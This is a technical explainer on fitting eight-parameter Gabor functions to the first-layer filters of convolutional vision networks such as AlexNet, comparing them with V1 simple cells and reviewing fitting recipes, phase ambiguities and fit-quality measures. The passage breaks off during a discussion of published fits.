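# Fitting Gabor functions to the first-layer filters of vision networks

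## Simple cells, first-layer filters and the Gabor function

A Gabor function is a cosine wave multiplied by a Gaussian (a bell-shaped curve), which gives a striped pattern that fades out from its centre. Neuroscientists use it to describe simple cells, which are neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes) that respond to edges or stripes of one orientation at one position. Networks trained to recognise images tend to learn similar patterns in their first layer. Fitting a Gabor function to such a pattern replaces a table of learned weights with a few numbers, including an orientation, a spatial frequency (how closely the stripes are packed) and a phase (where the stripes sit relative to the centre).

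### What a first-layer filter computes

A filter in a convolutional network is a small array of weights. The network lays the array over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight lying on it and adds up the products. Then it shifts the array a little and does the same again, with the same weights, until it has covered the image. For one patch the sum is

```
r = Σ w(i, j, c) · I(i, j, c) + b
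```

where w is the filter, I the patch, i and j count rows and columns, c counts colour channels, and b is a learned constant. A threshold usually follows: the network keeps r if it is positive and otherwise puts zero.

The standard example is AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest for recognising objects in photographs. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, gave its first layer 96 filters. Each is 11 pixels high, 11 wide and 3 colour channels deep, so it has 363 weights. The filters move in steps of 4 pixels, so each one produces 3,025 sums per image.

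Each weight applies to one colour of one pixel, so we can display the weights as a small colour picture. This picture also shows the filter's best stimulus, because among all patches with the same sum of squared pixel values, the patch proportional to the weights gives the largest r.

Second-layer filters cannot be displayed as colour images in the same way. In AlexNet they measure 5 × 5 × 48, and the 48 channels are the outputs of 48 first-layer filters after thresholding, normalisation and pooling (which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood). Each weight applies to the output of one first-layer filter at one relative position, so it does not correspond to a colour. The weights also cannot be multiplied back to the pixels, because thresholding and taking a maximum are not linear operations.

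### Simple cells and the receptive profile

The comparison with the brain starts from Hubel and Wiesel's (1959) *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*. They recorded from single cortical cells in anaesthetised cats while shining small spots of light on the retina. For each cell they marked where a spot raised the firing rate (excitatory regions) and where it lowered the rate or set off a burst when the light went out (inhibitory regions). One cell had a narrow vertical inhibitory strip, 1° of visual angle wide and 4° long, with an excitatory area on either side. Another had a vertical excitatory strip with inhibitory flanks. A vertical slit of light, 1° by 8°, drove this second cell strongly, but the same slit laid horizontally produced no response, even though it still crossed the excitatory strip. Hubel and Wiesel explained the difference by adding up the effects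 of the regions each slit covered. The vertical slit filled the excitatory strip and missed the flanks, while the horizontal slit covered a little of the strip and much of the flanks, so excitation and inhibition cancelled.

Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, classified 233 of 303 cortical cells as "simple" because they met four conditions. The receptive field divides into distinct excitatory and inhibitory regions; the effects of light add up within a region; the two kinds of region oppose each other; and one can use a map of these regions to predict how the cell will respond to spots of other shapes, still or moving. Cells earlier in the visual pathway, in the retina and the lateral geniculate body, meet the same conditions, but their regions are concentric circles, which have no orientation. The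 regions of a simple cell lie side by side with straight, parallel boundaries, which give the field an orientation.

Hubel and Wiesel's "axis" runs along the boundaries. From here on, the θ of the Gabor function is the direction in which the stripes alternate, perpendicular to that axis, so a cell with a vertical axis has θ = 0°.

Their maps recorded signs, not amounts. Putting a number at every point turns the map into a receptive profile, usually written ψ(x, y), and the cell's response to an image I then becomes a weighted sum over the image. Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, write it as

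```
z = ∫ I(x, y) ψ(x, y) dx dy
```

and say that it holds to a first approximation for simple cells. This is the filter's sum with infinitely small pixels and no constant, which is why the same function can be tried on both. What differs is how one gets hold of the weights. A network's are in a file. A neuron's have to be inferred from its responses, and the usual method, which Lindeberg (2025), in *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative and the affine Gabor models*, summarises, is to show many frames of random noise and reconstruct the profile on the assumption that the neuron is linear.

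### How the Gabor function came to describe them

In 1946 Dennis Gabor, who was thinking about telephones and radio, asked how precisely a signal can be confined in both time and frequency. A pure tone has an exact frequency but lasts forever, and an instantaneous click contains all frequencies. He showed that the product of a signal's spreads in time and frequency has a minimum, which a wave under a Gaussian envelope reaches. In 1980 Marcelja applied the idea to vision, replacing time with position. He pointed out that the measured profiles of simple cells, and their responses to gratings of different fineness, closely match symmetric and antisymmetric versions of Gabor's signals.

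Marcelja's version had one spatial dimension. Daugman's extension of 1985 has two, and it also gives a reason why the cortex might use such profiles. Movellan, in *Tutorial on Gabor Filters*, sets out the inequalities on which it rests. Take a pattern, treat its squared magnitude as a probability density, and call the standard deviations along its two axes Δx and Δy. Do the same with its Fourier transform, the list of waves that add up to the pattern, and call the results Δu and Δv. Then

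```
Δx · Δu ≥ 1/4π     and     Δy · Δv ≥ 1/4π
```

for any pattern whatever. Each wave in the Fourier transform is a point in a plane. Its distance from the origin is the wave's spatial frequency and its direction is the wave's orientation, so a pattern with a small spread in that plane is selective for both at once. Gabor functions reach the lower limit in both inequalities, and they do so whatever the proportions of the envelope. A long envelope buys finer discrimination of orientation and pays for it in knowledge of position along the stripes; a short one makes the opposite bargain. Daugman took the variety of shapes among simple cells as a sign that the cortex spreads itself over many such bargains, each of them optimal. How well the function fits recorded cells is a separate and partly unsettled matter.

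There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this argument. First, strictly, only the complex Gabor function, which combines a cosine and a sine version, reaches the limit. A single cell or filter has one real-valued profile, whose Fourier transform has two lobes on opposite sides of the origin, so its total spread is larger. Second, Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties of cortical cells*, held that the efficiency of a code should be defined only in relation to the images it is likely to encode, and the inequalities above do not involve images. A good fit would therefore not show that a cell or a network has the profile because it is optimal in Daugman's sense.

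### The formula and its eight parameters

The real-valued function that people fit to filters is

```
g(x, y) = A · exp( −x′²/2σx² − y′²/2σy² ) · cos( 2πf x′ + φ )

x′ =  (x − x0) cos θ + (y − y0) sin θ
y′ = −(x − x0) sin θ + (y − y0) cos θ
```

The exponential is the envelope and the cosine is the carrier. The two lower lines move the origin to the centre of the pattern and rotate the axes so that x′ runs across the stripes and y′ along them.

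| Parameter | What it does to the picture |
|---|---|
| A | Sets the contrast. A negative A swaps light and dark, exactly as adding 180° to φ does. |
| x0, y0 | Move the whole pattern, stripes and envelope together. |
| σx | Sets how far the pattern extends across the stripes, and so (with f) how many stripes are visible. |
| σy | Sets how long the stripes are. |
| θ | Turns the whole pattern. At 0° the stripes are vertical, at 90° horizontal. |
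| f | Sets how closely the stripes are packed. One full cycle of light and dark takes 1/f pixels. |
| φ | Slides the stripes under an envelope that stays put. |

Phase is the least intuitive of these parameters. Suppose A = 1, f = 1/8 (a cycle every 8 pixels) and σx = 2.5 pixels, which would suit a filter of AlexNet's size. With φ = 0°, the weight is 1 at the centre and about −0.28 at 4 pixels to either side, so the filter has a light bar between two fainter dark ones. With φ = 90°, the weight is zero at the centre and +0.73 and −0.73 at 2 pixels to either side, which makes an edge, light on one side and dark on the other. Hubel and Wiesel found both arrangements in the cat. Of the 116 simple cells whose regions they mapped fully enough to sort, 40 had a narrow centre with equal flanks and 17 had two regions side by side. Another 38 had a narrow centre with unequal flanks, which the formula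 produces when the phase is between these two values.

Phase also affects how a filter responds to uniform brightness. The textbook chapter *Filter Banks* notes that the sine version sums to zero, but the cosine version does so only if the envelope is wide enough. For the formula above, the sum of the weights is exp(−2π²f²σx²) · cos φ times the sum of the envelope. In the example, the weights sum to about 15% of the envelope's sum at φ = 0° and to zero at φ = 90°, so the bar-shaped filter would react to a uniformly bright patch and the edge-shaped one would not. Most simple cells with a narrow centre hardly react to diffuse light.

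The length of the stripes determines how selective the filter is for orientation. Movellan's approximation, rewritten for this formula, gives the range of orientations that produce at least half the maximum response as about 2 · arctan(0.187/(σy f)). With σy = 2.5 in the example, this is about 62°. Doubling σy would reduce it to about 33°, but stripes that long would extend beyond an 11-pixel patch, so small filters cannot be very selective, however they are trained.

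Movellan uses nine parameters instead of eight because he gives the envelope and the carrier separate angles. He reports that the two angles differ by a median of about 10° in cat cells. The eight-parameter form sets this difference to zero. This adds little error when the envelope is nearly round, because rotating a round envelope doesn't change it, but adds more when the envelope is long and thin.

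### The same patterns in trained networks

Krizhevsky and colleagues started AlexNet with random weights, drawn from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.01, and trained it only to name the objects in 1.2 million labelled photographs. When they displayed the 96 first-layer filters as pictures, they saw "a variety of frequency- and orientation-selective kernels, as well as various colored blobs" (a kernel is a filter). They had split the network over two graphics processors because one did not have enough memory. In every run, whatever the random starting weights, the filters on one processor became largely insensitive to colour and those on the other largely specific to it.

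Krizhevsky and colleagues made that observation by eye and fitted no function to the filters. The blobs suggested that stripes would not describe the whole layer. Bertoni and colleagues trained a network on small greyscale photographs and reported that Gabor functions can approximate its 64 filters of 7 × 7 weights. To follow the biology more closely, they had put a single learned filter in front of that layer to imitate the lateral geniculate body, so the 64 filters act on an already filtered image rather than on the pixels.

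### What the fitted numbers might stand for

The claim to be tested is that eight fitted numbers can stand in for the 49 weights of a 7 × 7 greyscale filter, or for the 121 weights in one colour channel of an AlexNet filter. People mean at least three things by "stand in for", and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

At its most modest, a Gabor fit means that the fitted values describe the filter's weights. Subtracting the fitted Gabor function from the filter should then leave little behind. This can be checked from the weights alone, without showing the network any images.

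A stronger claim, that the fitted numbers predict the filter's responses, does not follow from a close fit to its weights. The filter can be written as w = g + e, where g is the fitted function and e is the residual. Its response to a patch is the sum of the responses of g and e, and the size of e's response depends on the images as much as on e. For example, the residual might be a faint uniform tint, with the same small value at all 121 positions, that holds 2% of the filter's squared weights. The fit then describes the weights very well. But if a patch is evenly bright, with the filter's own stripes added at a tenth of the strength of that brightness, the tint contributes about 1.4 times as much to the response as the fitted stripes do. Nearly uniform patches are common in photographs. Conversely, a residual of fine pixel-to-pixel speckle can make the fit look poor but barely affect the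 responses, because photographs contain little detail of that kind.

The fitted Gabor parameters do not establish what a filter does for the network. Calling a filter with θ = 0° and φ = 90° a vertical-edge detector suggests that later layers use it as one. The first layer's weights and responses cannot settle this, because a later layer may rely heavily on the part of the filter that the fit leaves out, or ignore the filter altogether. To find out, one has to replace the learned filters with the fitted functions, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the network still gives the same answers.

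## Fitting the function to a filter

To fit a Gabor function to a filter, one looks for the values of A, x0, y0, σx, σy, θ, f and φ that make the sum of squared differences

```
E = Σ [ w(i, j) − g(x, y) ]²        with x = column j and y = row i
```

as small as possible. Any least-squares routine will return an answer. How much the answer is worth depends on which weights went in, how many there were, and where the search started.

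### Preparing the weights

The weights in a network's file apply to the numbers the network receives, and these are rarely raw pixel values. Most programs subtract a mean m from each colour channel and divide by a standard deviation s. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, start from the fact that a first layer's output (before the threshold) is a linear function of its input. This means that the scaling can move into the filter:

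```
Σ w · (I − m)/s + b  =  Σ (w/s) · I + constant
```

The weights on the original pixels are therefore w/s. With one grey channel, the division changes only A. With three channels, it also shifts the colour balance, though often very little. For example, PyTorch's ImageNet models divide red, green and blue by 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. Channel order is more likely to cause errors, since some older models, including the Caffe version of AlexNet, store blue first.

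Many networks also rescale the layer's output, a step known as batch normalisation. After training, this step subtracts a fixed mean from r, divides by a fixed standard deviation d, multiplies by a learned number γ and adds a second learned number. When it comes between the filter and the threshold, as in ResNet-50 (a 50-layer network from 2015), the effective filter is w · γ/d. This has the same centre, widths, orientation and frequency as w but a different amplitude, and a negative γ swaps light and dark. Comparing the amplitudes or phases of different filters therefore requires this correction. In the network of Bertoni and colleagues, the normalisation comes after the threshold, so it belongs with the next layer's weights and w needs no correction.

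Some models are trained on images that differ much more from photographs. Livezey and colleagues (2016), in *Learning overcomplete, low coherence dictionaries with linear inference*, trained on whitened patches of 8 × 8 pixels. Whitening removes the correlations between pixels by multiplying each patch by a matrix M. Applying a filter w to the whitened patch gives the same result as applying the filter Mᵀw to the original, but the two filters can look quite different. Xiong, Rodríguez-Sánchez and colleagues (2015), in *Diversity priors for learning early visual features*, also whitened their images, then squeezed the values into the range 0 to 1 with an S-shaped function. This function is not linear, so no filter on the original pixels is exactly equivalent to theirs.

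The same problem comes up when another layer precedes the one of interest. In *LGN-CNN*, Bertoni, Citti and Sarti (2019) put a single filter in front of the layer they studied, and fitted Gabor functions to the convolution of each filter with that first one. The combined filter approximates a filter on the image itself, and is exact only for patches where the threshold between the two layers cuts nothing off. For a later network with the same kind of front end, Bertoni and colleagues fitted the 7 × 7 weights directly, so those fits describe a filter on the already filtered image.

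Two conventions are worth checking before the fit. Image rows are numbered from the top down, so a positive θ rotates the pattern clockwise on the screen. Signal-processing routines for convolution rotate the filter by 180° before applying it, but network libraries do not. A fit to the rotated weights gives −φ instead of φ.

### Three colour channels, one function

The Gabor function has one value at each position and a colour filter has three. There are three common ways round this.

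The simplest method is to fit each channel separately. Imamura and Arizumi (2021), in *Gabor Filter Incorporated CNN for Compression*, did this with VGG-16, an image classifier with 64 first-layer filters, which required 192 fits. This method discards nothing in the weights before fitting, but it uses 24 parameters per filter and ignores the relationship between the channels. A filter that detects one edge can get three slightly different orientations, and a channel with almost no weight still gets an orientation, which is mostly noise. *Structured Weight Priors for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), which generates artificial first-layer filters from Gabor functions, also had to account for the relationship between channels. A black-and-white filter needs the same parameters in all three channels, and three independently drawn sets would almost never match, so the paper's procedure draws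 such filters explicitly, with a set probability.

Another choice is to fit brightness only. In a grey image the three channels are equal, so the filter's response depends only on the sum w_R + w_G + w_B, and that sum is the pattern to fit. The proportions used to turn photographs grey (roughly 0.30, 0.59 and 0.11) don't apply here, because they average pixel values, whereas a filter adds the contributions of its channels. Fitting the sum misses any pattern that cancels between channels. For example, if the red weights form stripes, the green weights are their exact negative and the blue weights are zero, the sum is zero everywhere, so the fit misses a strong, well-oriented colour filter.

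The third way is singular value decomposition. Write the filter as a matrix F with one row per pixel and one column per colour, and split it into

```
F = s1 · u1 · v1ᵀ + s2 · u2 · v2ᵀ + s3 · u3 · v3ᵀ        s1 ≥ s2 ≥ s3 ≥ 0
```

Each u is a spatial pattern, each v is a colour direction (three numbers, one per channel), and all have length 1. The first term is the closest approximation to the filter that uses a single pattern and a single colour direction. Fitting the Gabor function to s1 · u1 gives a description with ten parameters, the usual eight plus two for the colour direction. The first term fully reproduces the red-against-green filter that cancelled out in the brightness sum, with v1 = (0.71, −0.71, 0).

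Keeping only the first term discards the second and third. Suppose a filter combines a brightness edge with an unrelated red–blue pattern, and that s1 = 2, s2 = 1 and s3 = 0. The first term then holds 4/5 of the squared weights, so no Gabor function in one colour can account for more than 80% of them. Recording the share s1²/(s1² + s2² + s3²) next to the fit helps distinguish a filter that mixes two colour patterns from one whose shape a Gabor function fits poorly. The signs of u1 and v1 are also ambiguous, since (u1, v1) and (−u1, −v1) give the same product. Making the entry of v1 with the largest absolute value positive resolves this.

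The decomposition seems the best default for most purposes. Using brightness alone is adequate for questions about grey images, and it loses no information if the network was trained without colour, as Bertoni and colleagues' network was.

### Enough weights, and a long enough wavelength

| Size of filter | Example | Weights in one channel | Left over after eight parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | VGG-16 | 9 | 1 |
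| 7 × 7 | ResNet-50 | 49 | 41 |
| 11 × 11 | AlexNet | 121 | 113 |

A 3 × 3 pattern has only nine weights, so a Gabor function with eight adjustable numbers can come close to most such patterns, including random ones. A small residual is therefore little evidence of stripes. This is a problem because many successful networks use 3 × 3 filters in the first layer, as Chowers and Weiss mention.

One remedy is to fit fewer parameters. In *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters*, Hadji and Wildes (2020) fitted a reduced function to filters from AlexNet, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Its parameters were two frequency components, which together determine f and θ, and a single width for a round envelope centred on the filter. In the first layer, the errors were smallest for AlexNet and largest for VGG-16, and Hadji and Wildes suggest that filter size may be the reason. Fitting all eight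 parameters might well have reversed that order, since they could match almost any pattern in VGG-16's 3 × 3 filters. The error for a filter this small is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many parameters were free.

Imamura and Arizumi enlarged the first-layer filters of their networks from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7, trained the networks, and then fitted Gabor functions to the filters. This gives 49 weights per fit, but the fits describe the enlarged networks, not the original ones.

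The pixel grid also limits how short the wavelength can be. Along any row or column, a wave must span more than two pixels per cycle, because a shorter wave takes exactly the same values at the pixels as some longer one. For vertical stripes with the centre on a pixel, f = 0.75 with φ = 40° is indistinguishable from f = 0.25 with φ = −40°. Both f · |cos θ| and f · |sin θ| must therefore stay below 0.5. This allows diagonal stripes to be finer than vertical ones, down to a wavelength of about 1.4 pixels.

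Livezey and colleagues kept the wavelength above 2√2, or about 2.8 pixels, because they held that sampling corrupts anything shorter. This is stricter than necessary, and a fit to a genuine pattern with a wavelength of 2.5 pixels would end up at the bound. Still, a strict bound makes some practical sense. The envelope spreads a pattern's frequencies to both sides of f, so if f is just under the limit of 0.5, part of the pattern lies beyond it anyway. Imamura and Arizumi were too lenient and included a wavelength of 1 pixel. Their centres all lie on pixels, so a vertical pattern of that wavelength has the same carrier value at every pixel and appears as a blob without stripes. At 45° the same setting produces stripes with a wavelength of 2.4 pixels.

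Very long wavelengths cause a different problem. If a filter shows less than one cycle, a change in f can largely make up for a change in σx or φ, so the fit cannot separate their effects. Goncalves and Welchman (2017), in *“What Not” Detectors Help the Brain See in Depth*, had a similar problem. They used the fitted σ and f to calculate the width of the frequency band each filter passes, but the calculation returned no number for 13 of 56 filters, probably because the lower edge of the band, at f − 0.187/σ, fell below zero.

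### Where to start the search

The sum E has many local minima besides the global minimum. If the trial function's stripes are one stripe away from the filter's, or cross them at an angle, the two still match in places, and any small adjustment makes the match worse. An optimiser that can only decrease E stops there.

The Fourier transform gives good starting values for f and θ. Its largest peak lies at some pair of frequencies (u, v), in cycles per pixel across and down the filter, and then f = √(u² + v²) and θ is the direction of that point from the origin. It helps to surround the filter with zeros first, up to 64 × 64 say. An unpadded row of seven weights has values only at 0, 1/7, 2/7 and 3/7 cycles per pixel. Take the row

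```
0.1   −0.3   −0.5   0.8   0.6   −0.4   −0.1
```

at positions −3 to 3. Without padding the peak is at 2/7, or 0.286. With padding it is at 0.252. Goncalves and Welchman confined f to within 10% of the Fourier peak, which is sensible if the peak is accurate. Here, the range around 0.286 would run from 0.257 to 0.314 and would exclude the better value.

A grid of trial values does the same job more slowly but is less likely to go wrong on an unusual filter. Spacing the grid's frequencies by equal ratios works better than spacing them by equal steps. *GaborNet* (2019), which uses Gabor functions as the first layer of a network, starts them at wavelengths of 4, 5.7, 8, 11.3 pixels and so on, each √2 times the last. Chowers and Weiss found that the first layers of trained networks, taken as a whole, are most sensitive to intermediate frequencies and rather insensitive to very high and very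 low ones, so most of the grid should cover intermediate frequencies.

One can estimate the centre by averaging the pixel positions, weighting each by the square of the filter's value there. In the example row this gives x0 = 0.16. Livezey and colleagues fitted only the envelope to a blurred copy of the filter's absolute values, which gives a centre for each of several trial widths.

### Published recipes

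Imamura and Arizumi use only the grid at this stage, without optimisation. For a 7 × 7 filter they combine 5 amplitudes, 49 centres, 4 orientations, 4 phases, 5 widths, 5 wavelengths and 5 aspect ratios, which gives 490,000 functions. They take the function nearest to the weights and later let the network's training adjust it. A complete search cannot get stuck in a local optimum, but this one is coarse, and the nearest available orientation can be 22.5° off. The choice of amplitudes (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1) is a bigger weakness. A filter whose true amplitude is 0.1 is closer to the all-zero function than to its own pattern at 0.5, so the procedure tends to turn weak filters into blanks. In a later experiment, Imamura and Arizumi scaled the amplitudes to each filter's largest absolute weight, which deals with this problem.

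Ready-made banks work in a similar way. The code published as iitis' *Replacing the CNN first-layer filters with the Gabor filters* (2022) generates a bank from ranges of period, angle, phase and envelope width, and replaces each learned filter with the most similar entry by cosine similarity:

```
cosine similarity = Σ w·g / √( Σ w² · Σ g² )
```

Cosine similarity ignores amplitude, so it does not penalise filters with small weights. Its square equals the share of the filter's summed squared weights that g accounts for when A has its best value, so ranking by cosine similarity gives the same order as ranking by squared error with A free and positive. However, every pattern in the bank is centred in the filter, so the bank can only approximate an off-centre learned pattern by shifting the phase.

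Bertoni and colleagues used `curve_fit`, the general least-squares function in the Python library SciPy. It converges quickly from a good start because it follows the slope of E, and it also estimates how uncertain the parameters are and which of them vary together. If the user gives no starting values, it sets every parameter to 1, which is a poor start for this problem because f = 1 means one cycle per pixel, far beyond the limit.

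Xiong and colleagues fitted the full eight-parameter function to 200 units, each with 14 × 14 weights, by the Nelder–Mead method. This method needs no gradients. It keeps a set of trial points, nine for eight parameters, and repeatedly moves the worst one to the opposite side of the others. It is easy to use, but with this many parameters it often stalls before it reaches a minimum. Xiong and colleagues call their own fits "not very reliable" for this reason, and discarded the poor ones. This removes filters that have another shape, but also filters that a Gabor function would fit well if the optimiser had not failed. Repeating the fit from several other starting points would distinguish most of these cases.

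*Efficient Dictionary Learning with Sparseness-Enforcing Projections* (2016) used the same method on sets of 256 learned patterns, but reported only the mean values of three parameters. These means changed smoothly and always in the same direction as the learned code became sparser, which would be unlikely if failed fits had dominated them. Nelder–Mead may therefore be good enough for averages over a layer but not for conclusions about a single filter.

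Goncalves and Welchman trained a network to judge depth from pairs of images, one per eye, using filters that measure 19 × 19 pixels for each eye. They started training from vertical Gabor patterns, and the stripes were still vertical afterwards, so they took one horizontal row through each filter and fitted a one-dimensional function with five parameters to its 19 weights. They found starting values with a coarse grid search, then refined them by minimisation with bounds on the parameters. One row was enough to study how the position and phase of a pattern differ between the two eyes, which was their question. However, it does not give the stripe length, and it would give the wrong frequency for filters with other orientations.

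The most careful of these recipes comes from Livezey and colleagues, who chose it because it did best on generated filters. It runs in four rounds and keeps the best result of each:

1. For several envelope widths, fit the centre to the blurred absolute values.
2. For several orientations and frequencies, optimise orientation, phase and frequency.
3. From the best of these, optimise the centre, widths and phase again.
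4. Optimise everything together.

They searched over the logarithms of the squared widths so that no width could become negative. Singer, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway*, adapted the published code for a network that predicts the next frame of a film. Testing on generated filters is worthwhile with any optimiser, because the right answer is known only for those filters.

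A Gabor function can also be fitted to a unit's responses instead of its weights. *How Do Neural Networks Estimate Optical Flow?* (2020) did this for a deeper layer, where the weights do not apply to pixels. It showed the network moving gratings, used a grid search to find the one that produced the largest response, and adjusted a model consisting of a Gabor filter followed by a gain, a constant and a threshold until the model's responses agreed with the unit's. This is unnecessary for a first-layer filter, because the weights already determine the response to every grating.

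Fitted values from different sources are not directly comparable, because the formulas differ. These conversions lead to the eight-parameter form:

| Source | Its own form | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Imamura and Arizumi | width σ, aspect ratio γ, wavelength λ | σx = σ, σy = σ/√γ, f = 1/λ |
| Hadji and Wildes | envelope exp(−r²/σ²), frequency vector u | σx = σy = σ/√2, f = length of u ÷ 2π, θ = direction of u |
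| Livezey and colleagues | carrier sin(kx + ϕ), with x measured across the stripes from the origin of the coordinates | f = k/2π, φ = ϕ + k·c − 90°, where c is the centre's position on the same axis |

The last row is the easiest to get wrong. In that formula, moving the centre shifts the envelope but not the carrier, so the raw ϕ can't be used to tell whether the pattern is symmetric.

### Solving for amplitude and phase directly

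Six of the eight parameters need a search. The other two, A and φ, follow from simple algebra once the rest are fixed. The cosine of a sum splits into two terms, so

```
g = p · C − q · S            p = A cos φ,   q = A sin φ

C = envelope · cos(2πf x′)
S = envelope · sin(2πf x′)
```

With the centre, widths, θ and f fixed, C and S are two known patterns and g is a weighted sum of them. (They are the real and imaginary parts of the complex Gabor function that Movellan uses.) Finding the best p and q is ordinary linear regression, with one solution and no starting values:

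```
p · ΣC²  − q · ΣCS = ΣCw
p · ΣCS  − q · ΣS² = ΣSw

A = √(p² + q²),    φ = the angle of the point (p, q)
```

For the seven weights above, we fix x0 = 0, σ = 1.5 and f = 0.25. The carrier then completes a quarter of a cycle per pixel, so half of the entries are zero.

| x | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| C | 0 | −0.411 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.411 | 0 |
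| S | 0.135 | 0 | −0.801 | 0 | 0.801 | 0 | −0.135 |
| fitted g | 0.09 | −0.33 | −0.55 | 0.81 | 0.55 | −0.33 | −0.09 |

The sums are ΣC² = 1.338, ΣS² = 1.319, ΣCS = 0, ΣCw = 1.088 and ΣSw = 0.908. So p = 1.088/1.338 = 0.813 and q = −0.908/1.319 = −0.688, which gives A = 1.07 and φ = −40°. With this phase, the pattern is about halfway between a bar and an edge. The squared weights add up to 1.52 and the squared residuals to 0.011. The explained variance R², the share of the squared weights that the fit accounts for, is 1 − 0.011/1.52, or 0.99. This calculation does not subtract the mean of the weights first.

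One can now solve again with other values of the fixed parameters. R² drops to 0.89 at f = 0.20 and to 0.88 at f = 0.30, so even seven weights determine the frequency fairly well. The phase stays between −40° and −43°.

The centre behaves differently. Moving it to x0 = 0.16, the starting value from the squared weights, raises R² to 0.999 and changes φ from −40° to −25°. At x0 = 0.5, R² is 0.98 and φ is +5°, which describes an almost symmetric bar. The stripes stay in the same place on the pixels in all of these fits, but φ is measured from the centre of the envelope, so moving the centre by one pixel adds 360° · f to φ, which is 90° here. Phase is therefore the least reliable fitted number in a small filter, which is a reason to distrust phases from any bank or reduced formula that keeps the centre fixed.

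The linear step reduces the computation in every method above. It would shrink Imamura and Arizumi's grid from 490,000 functions to 24,500 and replace coarse amplitudes and phases with exact ones. An optimiser has to search only six dimensions instead of eight. For filters with an overall tint, one can add a constant to the function as one more known pattern in the regression. For a colour filter, one can share the centre, widths, θ and f among the three channels and solve for a separate p and q in each. This takes 12 parameters instead of 24 and allows stripes to sit at different positions in different colours, which the decomposition into a single pattern and a single colour does not.

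### Different numbers for the same picture

Two fits can return different parameters and draw exactly the same pattern. Turning the axes by 180° reverses x′, and a cosine does not change if its whole argument changes sign. And a negative amplitude is the same as half a cycle of phase. So

```
(θ, φ)  describes the same pattern as  (θ + 180°, −φ)
(A, φ)  describes the same pattern as  (−A, φ + 180°)
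```

Every pattern therefore has four descriptions if A may be negative and both angles run through a full circle. Making A positive, then bringing θ into the range from 0° up to 180°, and then bringing φ between −180° and 180° leaves only one. Suppose an optimiser returns A = −0.8, θ = 200° and φ = 30°. Making A positive changes φ to 210°. Subtracting 180° from θ gives 20° and flips the sign of φ, making it −210°, which is the same as 150°. The final description is A = 0.8, θ = 20°, φ = 150°.

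It is better to bring the parameters into their standard ranges after the search than to impose the ranges during it. Goncalves and Welchman restricted φ to between −180° and 180° while optimising. A search that starts at −175° is only 10° from a best value of 175°, but the bound lies between them, so the search has to cover the other 350°. Their grid search made such a start unlikely, and the linear step avoids the problem because the regression has no bounds.

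Whatever ranges are chosen for θ and φ, some nearly identical filters will have very different parameters. An edge filter with θ = 179° and φ = 90° looks almost the same as one with θ = 1° and φ = −90°, since the stripes differ by only 2°. Averaging their parameters gives θ = 90° and φ = 0°, which is a bar at right angles to both. Bertoni and colleagues avoided this by treating edges and bars separately. For the filters they classed as odd, with |φ| between 45° and 135°, they let θ run through all 360°, so that two edges with light and dark exchanged have orientations 180° apart. In the formula, this means keeping φ positive, which makes θ point from the light side to the dark side. For the even filters, they used a range of 180°, because a symmetric bar turned by 180° is the same bar.

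They also multiplied the even filters with a negative centre by −1 to make the pictures easier to compare. This changes the filter rather than just its description, because a filter with a light centre and one with a dark centre respond to different patches once the threshold has removed the negative values. A table of phases should therefore use the original signs.

Finally, the ranges do not help with some patterns. As f approaches zero, the stripes disappear and leave a blob of height A cos φ, so any A and φ that give that height fit equally well. If the blob is also round, the filter has no orientation. θ can then take any value, and the fitted value is often just the one the search started from.

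## Judging how good the fit is

Whether the eight fitted parameters describe a filter depends on how much of the filter they leave unexplained and on how well the same procedure fits filters without stripes. Even a fit that reproduces the weights almost exactly can leave some parameters poorly constrained.

### Correlation, cosine similarity and R²

Cosine similarity compares a filter w and its fit g as they stand. The correlation r is the same calculation after subtracting from each array its own mean. Explained variance comes in two versions:

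```
R² (mean kept)     =  1 − Σ(w − g)² / Σ w²
R² (mean removed)  =  1 − Σ(w − g)² / Σ(w − w̄)²        w̄ = mean weight
```

Both versions are in use. *Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation*, which describes a 2025 spiking-neuron model of V1, divides the squared residuals by the squared values of the receptive profile, so its fit error is 1 minus the first version. Deng, Ding and colleagues (2026) use the second version in *Inhibition benefits neural system identification*.

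At the best amplitude, R² with the mean kept is the square of the cosine similarity, and if the fit also includes a free constant, R² with the mean removed is r². Without the constant it can fall far below r², because a correlation ignores any difference in overall level. The row of seven weights fitted earlier shows how much this matters. Add 0.5 to every weight, leave the centre, width and frequency alone, and solve again for A and φ:

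| Measure | Original row | Row with 0.5 added |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.996 | 0.69 |
| R², mean kept | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| R², mean removed | 0.99 | −0.20 |

The stripes are the same in both columns. Adding a constant to the fitted function would bring all four measures back above 0.99. Keeping the mean also has a drawback, because it raises a fit's score for matching the overall level. In the shifted row, a flat patch with no pattern accounts for 56% of the squared weights. It therefore helps to report the version used and whether the fit had a constant.

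A fit can also have a high correlation and still leave a large residual. The next table assumes that R² = r², and its last column gives the typical size of the residual relative to the variation in the filter, √(1 − r²).

| Correlation | Variance unexplained | Relative size of the residual |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 84% | 0.92 |
| 0.80 | 36% | 0.60 |
| 0.93 | 14% | 0.37 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 0.31 |
| 0.98 | 4% | 0.20 |

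### Published fits and the filters they left out

Bertoni and colleagues kept the 48 of their 64 filters that correlated best with the fitted Gabor functions. The mean correlation for these 48 was 92.61%, so the fits left no more than about 14% of the variance unexplained on average.

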